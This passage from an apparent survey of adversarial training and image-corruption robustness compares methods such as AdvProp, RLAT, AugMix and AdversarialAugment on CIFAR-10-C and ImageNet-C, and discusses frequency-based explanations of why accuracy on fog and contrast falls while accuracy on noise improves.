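Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ∞ radii. The standard model averaged about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 raised the average to 82.7%, but training at the usual 8/255 lowered it slightly, to 73.8%.

The network that Ford and colleagues tested had gained 4.6 points at 8/255, so training at that radius can raise average accuracy on one network and lower it on another. The gain at a well-chosen radius is more consistent. On a larger Wide ResNet, training at the best ℓ∞ radius raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.8%. Kireev and colleagues chose the best radius by its score on the test corruptions themselves, which could have inflated the gain, but choosing it by the benchmark's four spare corruptions gave the same radius on CIFAR-10.

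They also varied the radius of ℓ2 adversarial training and recorded each corruption separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent for most of their radii and a selection of the corruptions, with the standard model at radius 0:

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
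| Glass blur | 56.6 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 83.7 | 78.6 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
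| Average of 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy on fog and contrast falls with every increase in radius, starting with the smallest radius, 0.01. Spread evenly over the 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that size would alter each value by less than a twentieth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Training against changes this small raises accuracy by 12.5 points on Gaussian noise and 6.7 on JPEG compression, but lowers it by 1.8 points on fog and 4.1 on contrast. Choosing a smaller radius from the sweep therefore doesn't avoid the losses.

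Lower clean accuracy explains little of the damage at small radii. Between radius 0 and 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only 1.5 points, from 95.1% to 93.6%, while accuracy falls by 11.0 points on fog and 12.9 on contrast. Between 0.5 and 1, accuracy falls by similar amounts on fog (7.4 points), contrast (6.5), brightness (6.4) and Gaussian noise (5.4), which looks like a general loss of accuracy. Most of the damage particular to fog and contrast has happened by radius 0.5.

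The best radius also depends on the corruption. Robustness to frost is highest at a radius of about 0.05, and robustness to impulse noise is highest at 0.5. For fog, contrast and brightness, no adversarial training works best. A radius of 0.1 gives the best average across corruptions.

Kireev and colleagues wrote that ℓ2 adversarial training improves accuracy on every type of corruption, by which they meant the four groups of noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. The digital group improves only because large gains on pixelation and JPEG compression outweigh the loss on contrast. Average accuracy on weather falls slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, when their results for single corruptions are grouped as in the benchmark. They did note the losses on fog and contrast elsewhere.

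The size of a corruption doesn't predict whether adversarial training will help with it. At the highest severity, Kireev and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 distance from the clean image of 10.2 for fog and 13.0 for brightness. Both distances are at least a hundred times the best training radius, yet adversarial training at that radius lowers accuracy by 11 points on fog and only about 1 point on brightness.

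Choosing the best radius helps less on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues trained the same design on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their best ℓ2 radius raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 48.4%, and their best ℓ∞ radius raised it to 47.7%. The ℓ2 model was 0.8 points worse than the standard model at the mildest severity and 2.5 points better at the highest. Its accuracy on clean images was 86.3%, compared with 86.6% for the standard model. So a small radius avoids the large average losses that Rusak and colleagues found in ImageNet models, but it doesn't reproduce the gain of nearly nine points on CIFAR-10.

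*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that the radius also affects robustness to misleading correlations in the training data, which is different from robustness to corruptions. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can harm this kind of robustness, but the 2026 study found counterexamples at smaller radii.

### Overfitting to one level of noise

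Kireev and colleagues next compared adversarial training with other methods on the same ResNet-18, tuning each for the best average accuracy. The table gives each method's CIFAR-10-C accuracy in per cent. The next two subsections explain AdvProp and RLAT, which are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
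| Standard | 47.1 | 83.8 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 74.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.6 | 83.9 | 91.9 | 83.1 | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 87.8 | 78.8 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 90.8 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 85.0 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 83.4 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 |
| AdvProp | 77.0 | 87.1 | 92.8 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| RLAT | 86.0 | 87.2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 84.1 |

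The gradient penalty is the simplest of these methods. It penalizes the network during training when the loss changes steeply with the image's pixel values. Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation are both equivalent to such a penalty when the radius or the noise is small enough. On its own, the penalty produces a weaker version of the same pattern, with a gain of 20 points on Gaussian noise and drops of 5 points on fog and 8 on contrast. This suggests that making a network less sensitive to small changes in its input is enough to cause the drops, even without an attack or added noise.

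The two rows for Gaussian noise differ by 4.5 points on average. Kireev and colleagues traced the difference to the way random noise behaves when an image has thousands of values. The length of a noise vector with standard deviation σ and d entries is almost always very close to σ√d, because the random variations in so many entries average out. For training, this means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\sqrt{d}}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big].$$

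With σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10, σ√d is about 2.77, and nearly every noisy training image lies between 2.67 and 2.87 from its original. If every image in training has this noise, the network is almost never trained on clean or slightly noisy images. Training lowers the average loss on a thin shell around each original image but does not directly lower the loss closer to the original.

Kireev and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by adding noise of various strengths to 1,000 test images. For the network trained with σ = 0.05 on every image, the loss was lowest at a noise level just under 0.05 and higher above and below it. They call this σ-overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted the strength of the training noise as well as its type.

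Leaving half of each batch clean mostly solved the overfitting on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2%, and accuracy on defocus blur, which adds no noise, rose by 7.7 points. The overfitting was worse on ImageNet-100, where adding even the weakest noise tested to every image lowered average corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%. Adding noise to only half the images raised it to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy by almost three points. Some overfitting also remained, since the loss peaked at a noise level of about 0.2 and fell at higher levels.

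Fixing the overfitting also recovers part of the accuracy lost on fog and contrast, but less than half. Training with Gaussian noise on every image lowers accuracy by 17.0 points on fog and 18.0 on contrast, and training with noise on half the images still lowers it by 9.8 and 10.1. Most of the loss on these two corruptions therefore has some other cause.

Adversarial training doesn't overfit in this way. It minimizes the maximum loss over all changes to the image up to a given radius, so it also limits the loss for smaller changes. In the same test, the loss of a network trained at ℓ2 radius 0.1 had no dip at a particular noise level. Replacing some of the adversarial images with clean ones brought no improvement either.

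The argument about the ball is only part of the explanation. Kireev and colleagues used a one-step attack, which always places the altered image on the surface of the ball, so their training images were also all at a single distance from the clean images. They suggest that the size of the change matters too. The best ℓ2 radius is 0.1, while noise with σ = 0.05 moves an image almost 28 times as far, which leaves a much larger gap between the clean image and the training images where the network can behave differently.

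### Separate normalization for adversarial images

AdvProp changes how a network processes adversarial images during training. Most image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using their mean and variance. The layers compute these values from the current batch of images during training and use stored averages at test time. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) argued that clean and adversarial images produce different statistics, and that a single set of layers works poorly for both.

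AdvProp therefore gives the network a second set of normalization layers. The attack uses this second set to produce adversarial versions of a batch. The clean images then pass through the original set and the adversarial images through the second. Both kinds of image share all the other weights, which training updates to reduce the combined loss. After training, the network uses only the original set of normalization layers.

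For EfficientNet-B7, a large and accurate network, AdvProp improved clean ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and the ImageNet-C score by 6.5. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reproduced the method on a ResNet-50 and found gains of 0.8 and 6.5. By contrast, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues lost ten points of accuracy on ImageNet-C. Adversarial images can therefore help in training on large photographs if the network also trains on clean images and keeps separate statistics for the two kinds of image.

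On CIFAR-10-C, AdvProp's average accuracy of 82.9% is only 0.2 points above ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training at its best radius. Kireev and colleagues saw this as a reason to prefer the simpler method, since AdvProp takes up to 50% longer to train. AdvProp looks more useful on some individual corruptions. On fog, it scores 88.2%, about the same as the standard model, while ℓ2 adversarial training loses 11 points. On contrast, it scores 68.6%, 7.8 points below the standard model but 5.1 above ℓ2 training. However, it gains less on noise.

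The ℓ2 sweep suggests that AdvProp is more than a weaker form of adversarial training, although a smaller radius would also trade some noise robustness for better results on fog. At radius 0.05, ordinary ℓ2 training nearly matches AdvProp on Gaussian noise (76.0% accuracy against 77.0%), but its accuracy on fog is only 80.8%, seven points below AdvProp's. The comparison is imperfect because AdvProp used ℓ∞ attacks, but the radius alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. On this network, AdvProp almost removes the trade-off for fog and reduces it for contrast.

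### Measuring distance inside the network

The ℓ2 norm is a crude measure of how different two pictures look. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tried LPIPS, a distance based on how differently a neural network responds to two images:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\, \|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2.$$

Here φₗ(x) is the output of the network's layer l on input x, and the constants αₗ weight the layers. On most kinds of corruption, LPIPS tracks a standard model's errors better than ℓ2 distance does. For example, the most severe fog is closer to the clean image than the most severe brightening in ℓ2 distance, but it is two and a half times as far in LPIPS, and it causes many more errors.

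Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because checking the distance requires running a network. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) instead changes the outputs of several layers directly, without requiring that any real image could produce those outputs. For each layer, it computes the direction that raises the loss fastest and adds a change of fixed length in that direction. Training with RLAT on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method.

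RLAT, which trains against LPIPS, raised the CIFAR-10-C average from 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training to 84.1%, mainly through better results on noise and glass blur. Its accuracies on fog and contrast were each about a point lower, even though LPIPS treats fog as a large change.

Perceptual adversarial training, the slower method by Laidlaw and colleagues, searches for actual images within an LPIPS radius. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021) obtained its results on individual corruptions from Laidlaw's group for *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*. The perceptually trained network classified 61.2% of low-contrast images correctly, compared with 52.1% for an ℓ∞-trained network and 84.0% for a standard one. On fog it was no better than the ℓ∞-trained network, and its accuracy on clean images was 4.4 points lower.

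### Training on varied image transformations

Other methods train on a wide variety of altered images without using adversarial attacks. AugMix applies several short, random chains of simple operations to an image and mixes the results. An optional Jensen–Shannon loss term penalizes the network for predicting differently on different versions of the same image.

AugMix improves accuracy on the corruptions where adversarial training reduces it. In Calian and colleagues' tests with a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10-C, AugMix raised accuracy from 83.0% to 92.8% on fog and from 71.4% to 94.0% on contrast. Part of the gain may come from AugMix operations that look similar to the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues pointed to posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels and resembles JPEG compression.

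Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with RLAT to see whether adversarial training adds anything:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 86.6 | 52.3 |
| AugMix and RLAT | 88.5 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with Jensen–Shannon term | 88.6 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with Jensen–Shannon term and RLAT | 89.6 | 61.1 |

RLAT adds between 1.0 and 2.5 points in each case. On CIFAR-10-C, the Jensen–Shannon term adds about as much to plain AugMix as RLAT does, and on ImageNet-100-C it adds much more. The two methods are therefore complementary on average, and adversarial training can still be worth adding to a strong augmentation method. But the averages don't show whether the combination removes the trade-off, since RLAT on its own also gained on average while losing 12 points on fog.

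Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that an automatic search had selected for clean accuracy. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because both are corruptions in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10-C, the network trained this way correctly classified 95% of foggy images and 95% of low-contrast images, compared with 90% and 82% for their standard model. Its average accuracy across corruptions was 86%, and its mCE was 64, compared with 108 for the adversarially trained network. It did worse than the standard model only on pixelation, by 2.5 points.

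On ImageNet, with corruptions applied in memory, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 57% to 65% on fog, from 44% to 57% on contrast and from 45% to 58% on Gaussian noise. Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy on Gaussian noise to 70% but lowered it to 47% on fog and 36% on contrast. Augmentation can therefore improve robustness to noise, fog and contrast together, though AutoAugment's gain on noise was about half that of Gaussian augmentation. Yin and colleagues cautioned that their AutoAugment network was still less robust than the standard model at some spatial frequencies.

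Training on a variety of corruptions does not always help much with a new one. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions they could implement except one, then tested each network on the held-out corruption. Accuracy on held-out contrast was 90%, eight points above the standard model's. On held-out fog it was 90.6%, barely above the standard model's 90.0%, even though the training images included contrast, brightness, noise and several kinds of blur.

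AutoAugment and AugMix avoid the trade-off because they are not designed to make a model adversarially robust. When Calian and colleagues attacked their AugMix network with perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5, it classified 0.1% of the images correctly.

Recent work on corruption robustness often builds on this kind of training. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the filters in a network whose outputs change least when an image is corrupted. Their method keeps these filters and replaces the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of them. It lowered the ImageNet-C mCE of an AugMix-trained network from 72.8 to 68.1, but clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points. It also lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with stronger augmentation and newer optimization methods from 66.5 to 61.5. Neither the method nor the training of these two networks used adversarial attacks.

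### Attacks that search over corruptions

AdversarialAugment, a method from Calian and colleagues, keeps the worst-case search but searches over the weights of a second network. This network takes in a picture and outputs a picture, like a network built to sharpen low-resolution images. With its original weights, it returns roughly the same picture. The attack changes the weights, by at most 1.5% of the size of each layer, to make the output as hard as possible for the classifier. Small changes to the weights can shift colours over the whole picture, which an attack with a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ radius can do only to a limited extent.

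The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with error rates converted to percentage accuracy. The last column is accuracy under attack within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| Training | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average of 15 | Under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.2 | 83.0 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 81.4 | 59.9 | 43.8 | 76.4 | 51.7 |
| ℓ2 adversarial training, radius 0.5 | 87.2 | 66.1 | 55.2 | 82.6 | 67.1 |
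| AdversarialAugment, sharpening network | 72.7 | 88.2 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 9.3 |
| AdversarialAugment, compression network | 73.5 | 59.1 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 23.0 |
| AugMix | 72.7 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 87.7 | 0.1 |
| AugMix and AdversarialAugment | 82.7 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 90.6 | 6.9 |

AdversarialAugment with the sharpening network improved on the standard model for all fifteen corruptions and raised clean accuracy by two points. Calian and colleagues also tested whether the worst-case search was necessary by replacing it with random weight changes. Average accuracy was then 71.7%, about a point above the standard model, and accuracy on contrast was almost the same as the standard model's. Just two steps of search raised the average to 82.1% and accuracy on contrast to 87.4%.

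This is strong evidence that training on worst cases does not in itself make a network worse on fog and contrast. The effect depends on the set of changes the attack searches over. The compression network, which removes fine detail and blurs small pictures, supports the same conclusion with a case where accuracy fell. Training with it lowered accuracy by 24 points on fog and 14 points on contrast. Clean accuracy also fell by 16 points, so for contrast there is no sign of harm beyond the general loss.

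AdversarialAugment removes the trade-off between corruptions on CIFAR-10, but the sharpening network has little protection against the small pixel changes that adversarial training was designed to stop. Under ℓ2 attack, it classified 9.3% of images correctly, compared with 67.1% for ℓ2 adversarial training. It also gained less on noise.

On ImageNet, the method reversed the usual pattern. Using four image-to-image networks together, it raised accuracy from 53.9% to 58.1% on fog and from 36.7% to 51.5% on contrast, but lowered it from 26.8% to 23.7% on Gaussian noise.

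Model-based adversarial training uses corruptions learned from examples. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on pictures of traffic signs. A separate generator had already learned to add realistic snow or rain to a clean picture, using a code that controls how the weather looks. For each training image, the attack took ten steps to find the code that most increased the classifier's loss. The simplest alternative drew one code at random.

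In the most severe rain, the standard model classified 57.9% of signs correctly, compared with 54.0% for ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training. AugMix, which was very effective on CIFAR-10-C, reached only 29.7%, although this version left out the Jensen–Shannon term. Model-based adversarial training reached 62.8% with severe rain in its training images and 70.2% with milder rain. In the most severe snow, it reached 75.8%, while the standard model and ordinary adversarial training were both below 70%.

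Random codes did nearly as well as the search. They reached 76.1% accuracy in the most severe snow and, after training on milder rain, 66.1% in the most severe rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the two approaches on accuracy and on how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy, and found a statistically significant difference only in accuracy on rain. The search mattered far more in AdversarialAugment, probably because random changes to a sharpening network's weights rarely produce anything like a common corruption, while every code in a rain generator produces rain.

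The generators also need pictures of the relevant weather, so the results show how to prepare for a known corruption but provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. Robustness may well transfer poorly to those, as it did between blur and noise in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*.

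## Frequency experiments and the explanation they support

Adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and a gradient penalty all raise accuracy on noise and lower it on fog and contrast, so these effects probably have a common cause. Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the cause is a change in which spatial frequencies the network relies on. Noise and blur mostly disturb high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly disturb low ones. Training on small perturbations makes a network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, so it does better on noise and blur but worse on fog and reduced contrast.

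This can only happen if both high and low frequencies contain enough information to identify objects. Yin and colleagues checked this by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy. A network classified over 30% of the photographs correctly when only low frequencies were left, which made them look like blobs of colour. Accuracy reached 50% with only high frequencies, although those photographs looked almost blank to a person.

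High frequencies are informative, but noise easily obscures them because photographs have so little energy there. For example, a 32-by-32 image might have brightness with a standard deviation of 0.2 and energy that falls as the inverse square of frequency. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the image has about 40 times as much energy as the noise at frequencies up to four cycles per image, but only about twice as much at all higher frequencies combined. A network trained on such noisy images should therefore benefit from relying more on broad shading than on fine detail.

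### Which frequencies each corruption changes

The first step in this explanation uses the spectrum of C(X) − X, the change that a corruption C makes to a clean image X. Yin and colleagues averaged these spectra over the CIFAR-10 validation images at severity 3, and many of the blurs, like noise, fell on the high-frequency side.

It may seem odd to call blur a high-frequency corruption, since a blurred picture contains mostly low frequencies. But the measurement concerns what the corruption changes, and blur changes fine detail by removing it. Ordinary blur multiplies the image's coefficient at each frequency k by some factor h(k), so the change is

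$$\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)(k) = (h(k)-1)\,\mathcal{F}(X)(k).$$

A three-by-three average therefore weakens stripes with one cycle per image by about 1% and a checkerboard by 89%. Reducing contrast fits the same formula, but it weakens every frequency above zero by the same proportion. A network that never used fine detail loses little when blur removes it, but reducing contrast also weakens the frequencies the network does use.

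Other papers use the labels differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* calls Gaussian blur its low-frequency corruption. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) puts blur in a medium-frequency group with pixelation and JPEG compression. A claim that a method helps with "low-frequency corruptions" can therefore mean opposite things in two papers.

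### Adding chosen frequencies to the image

To find out which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added them to test images one at a time. Let U be a striped pattern with a single direction and spacing, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1. The altered image is

$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U,$$

where v sets the strength and r is +1 or −1 at random. They did this separately in each colour channel and recorded the network's error rate. Repeating it for every possible U fills in a Fourier heat map, with one cell for each frequency.

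On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues added stripes with a norm of 4 to 1,000 test images. These stripes are easy to see, since they raise and lower the brightness of a channel by up to about 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and one trained with Gaussian augmentation were much more accurate at high frequencies, but less accurate than the standard network at the very lowest, a loss that Yin and colleagues called "subtle but distinct".

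They repeated the test on the whole ImageNet validation set with a norm of 15.7, which makes the stripes a little over half as strong. Gaussian augmentation again helped at high frequencies and hurt at low ones. The comparison did not include an adversarially trained network, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

A second test used random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise drawn for each colour channel, then rescaled the result to a norm of 8. Without rescaling, the narrower bands would have contained weaker noise, because filtering removes energy. The narrowest low-frequency band they discussed had a bandwidth of 3, a three-by-three block of coefficients around zero frequency. It contains only uniform shifts in brightness and patterns with at most one cycle across or down the image. On this noise, the standard network had less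 than half the error rate of either of the other two networks. On noise limited to high frequencies, the other two did far better than the standard network.

Both tests control what goes into the image, so they show which frequencies cause errors in each network, but not whether the low-frequency weakness lowers accuracy on fog and contrast. A network could have both problems for separate reasons.

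### Filters placed before the network

A more direct test is to make a network ignore some frequencies by design and measure its corruption robustness. Yin and colleagues did this by training networks with a fixed filter in front, without adversarial examples or added noise.

On CIFAR-10, the low-pass filter had a bandwidth of 15. It kept patterns with up to seven cycles in each direction, or 225 of the 1,024 coefficients. The high-pass filter had a bandwidth of 31 and was much milder. It removed only the coefficients with zero cycles across or zero cycles down, which amounts to removing the average brightness of every row and column. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over severities:

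| Corruption | Standard | Adversarial training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 | 62.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
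| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Average of 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

The low-pass filter alone reproduces much of the effect of adversarial training. It lowers accuracy by 8 points on fog and 13 on contrast, and raises it by 31 points on glass blur and 18 on pixelation. Across all fifteen corruptions, the changes in accuracy from the filter correlate at 0.80 with those from adversarial training. The filtered network has higher average accuracy across the corruptions than the adversarially trained one, partly because it keeps more of its clean accuracy.

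The match is weakest on noise, where the filter gains 5 to 7 points and adversarial training gains 11 to 15. The filter lets through about 22% of the energy of Gaussian noise, so the noise keeps nearly half its original amplitude, and the filtered network's training did not prepare it for this noise. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network ignore some frequencies and also become less sensitive to changes in the frequencies it still uses.

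The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C. The drop was 2 points on fog and 4 on contrast, but 14 on shot noise and 18 on impulse noise.

The ImageNet results are more striking. Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, with a low-pass bandwidth of 45 and a high-pass bandwidth of 223 on images 224 pixels wide:

| Corruption | Standard | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
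|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 49.0 | 39.8 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |

The high-pass filter improved accuracy by 7 points on fog and 5 on contrast, though it slightly lowered clean accuracy. The low-pass filter lowered accuracy by 17 points on fog and 10 on contrast. Changing only which frequencies reach the network can therefore raise or lower accuracy on fog and contrast, and accuracy on blur and noise moves in the opposite direction.

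This is the paper's best causal evidence. It shows that ignoring high frequencies is enough to produce the trade-off. It doesn't prove that adversarially trained networks lose accuracy on fog for the same reason, although the similar results across corruptions make that likely.

A gentler intervention had a much smaller effect. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) added a term to the training loss that pushed a ResNet-18 towards low-frequency information. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by only 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.6%. The method helped most with blur, as did Yin's low-pass filter.

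### Accuracy change and high-frequency energy

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a corruption's spectrum predicts how much a training method will help. They measured the share of the corruption's energy at high frequencies as

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where H is a high-pass filter with a bandwidth of 27, and averaged this over all validation images and all five severities. The filter keeps 729 of the 1,024 coefficients, those with at least three cycles both across and down. A change with equal energy at every frequency would therefore score about 0.71.

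They plotted each corruption's high-frequency share against the difference in accuracy from the standard network, and fitted a straight line for each training method. For adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation and the low-pass filter, accuracy gains tended to grow with the share, and losses appeared at low shares. For the high-pass filter, accuracy losses tended to grow with the share.

The plot shows only a correlation, and corruptions differ in many ways besides their spectra. The fifteen corruptions also provide less evidence than fifteen unrelated ones would, because three are kinds of noise and five are kinds of blur. A straight line fitted through these clusters mostly compares noise and blur with fog, contrast and brightness.

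### The frequencies of adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are another clue to which frequencies a network uses. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it is most effective when it changes the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Yin and colleagues ran PGD on the test images and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations' energy was spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, with much more at high frequencies than in photographs. Against the adversarially trained network, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, and the spectrum resembled that of ordinary photographs.

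Other experiments suggest that the frequencies in an attack depend on which frequencies the network is sensitive to. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacked networks at successive points in standard training. The perturbations were mostly low-frequency at first, then became higher-frequency and smaller as training went on. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) compared datasets and found that attacks on Tiny ImageNet did most of their damage at low frequencies, where networks trained on that dataset were also most vulnerable.

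Removing high frequencies is not enough to protect a standard network against attacks. Yin and colleagues pointed out that the standard network makes errors at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker who cannot use high frequencies can use lower ones. The same objection applies to JPEG compression, which researchers have proposed as a defence roughly on the grounds that it removes high frequencies.

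A perturbation can also have a lot of energy at frequencies that do little harm. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much damage each part of the spectrum did. They built images that combined some frequencies of an adversarial example with the remaining frequencies of its clean original. The middle and high frequencies of the adversarial example did most of the damage for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while the low and middle frequencies did most of it for an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

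They also put adversarial examples through low-pass filters of increasing bandwidth. The accuracy of standard convolutional networks first rose to about 40% as more of the picture came through, then fell to zero as the filter let through still higher frequencies. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks did not collapse in this way. These experiments isolate the effect of each frequency band on a given network, which average spectra cannot do.

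The shift towards low frequencies is much clearer on CIFAR-10 than on larger photographs. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the frequencies that most influenced the output moved from high to low after adversarial training. On the other two datasets, they were already low to middling in standard networks, and adversarial training only concentrated them further. Shrinking the larger images did not remove the difference, so it probably comes from the content of the datasets.

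Maiya and colleagues also trained standard networks on images with randomly chosen frequencies missing. When 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies was missing, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. ImageNet networks evidently depend heavily on low frequencies even without adversarial training, which may help explain why adversarially trained ImageNet networks do so badly on fog and contrast. It also means that adversarial training can shift them less toward low frequencies. Yin and colleagues described such a shift, but their evidence for it in adversarially trained networks comes from CIFAR-10.

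### Why small perturbations can change which frequencies a network uses

Adversarial training moves each training image only slightly, so it is surprising that it can make a network ignore a large part of the spectrum. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, studied this with a quantity called the margin. The margin of an image x in a band of frequencies S is the size of the smallest change within that band that makes the network F give a different label:

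$$\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x).$$

A large margin in a frequency band means that the network is insensitive to changes in that band. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the margins were similar at all frequencies. Adversarial training increased them at all frequencies, and most at high ones, even though the perturbations used during training had almost all of their energy at low frequencies.

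Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reproduced this kind of side effect with artificial data that had 100 dimensions and two classes. One direction separated the classes simply, with each class on its own side, but only by a small distance ε. In another direction, the classes alternated in widely spaced bands. When ε was below 0.2, the network almost ignored the simple direction and learned the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the simple direction. Moving the training points slightly in one direction therefore changed how the network used another. This might be why even a very small perturbation radius lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, though the artificial data contained no images or spatial frequencies.

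On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, standard networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then trained new networks on the same images with their high and low frequencies swapped. The pattern of margins largely swapped too, which shows that it depends on the data and not just on the network's design.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 images that had been filtered to remove high frequencies became insensitive to those frequencies, but lost only about three points of accuracy on the original test images. A standard network classified only 27% of the filtered images correctly. Standard training had made it depend on fine detail, even though a network can be nearly as accurate without it.

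### Mixing two pictures

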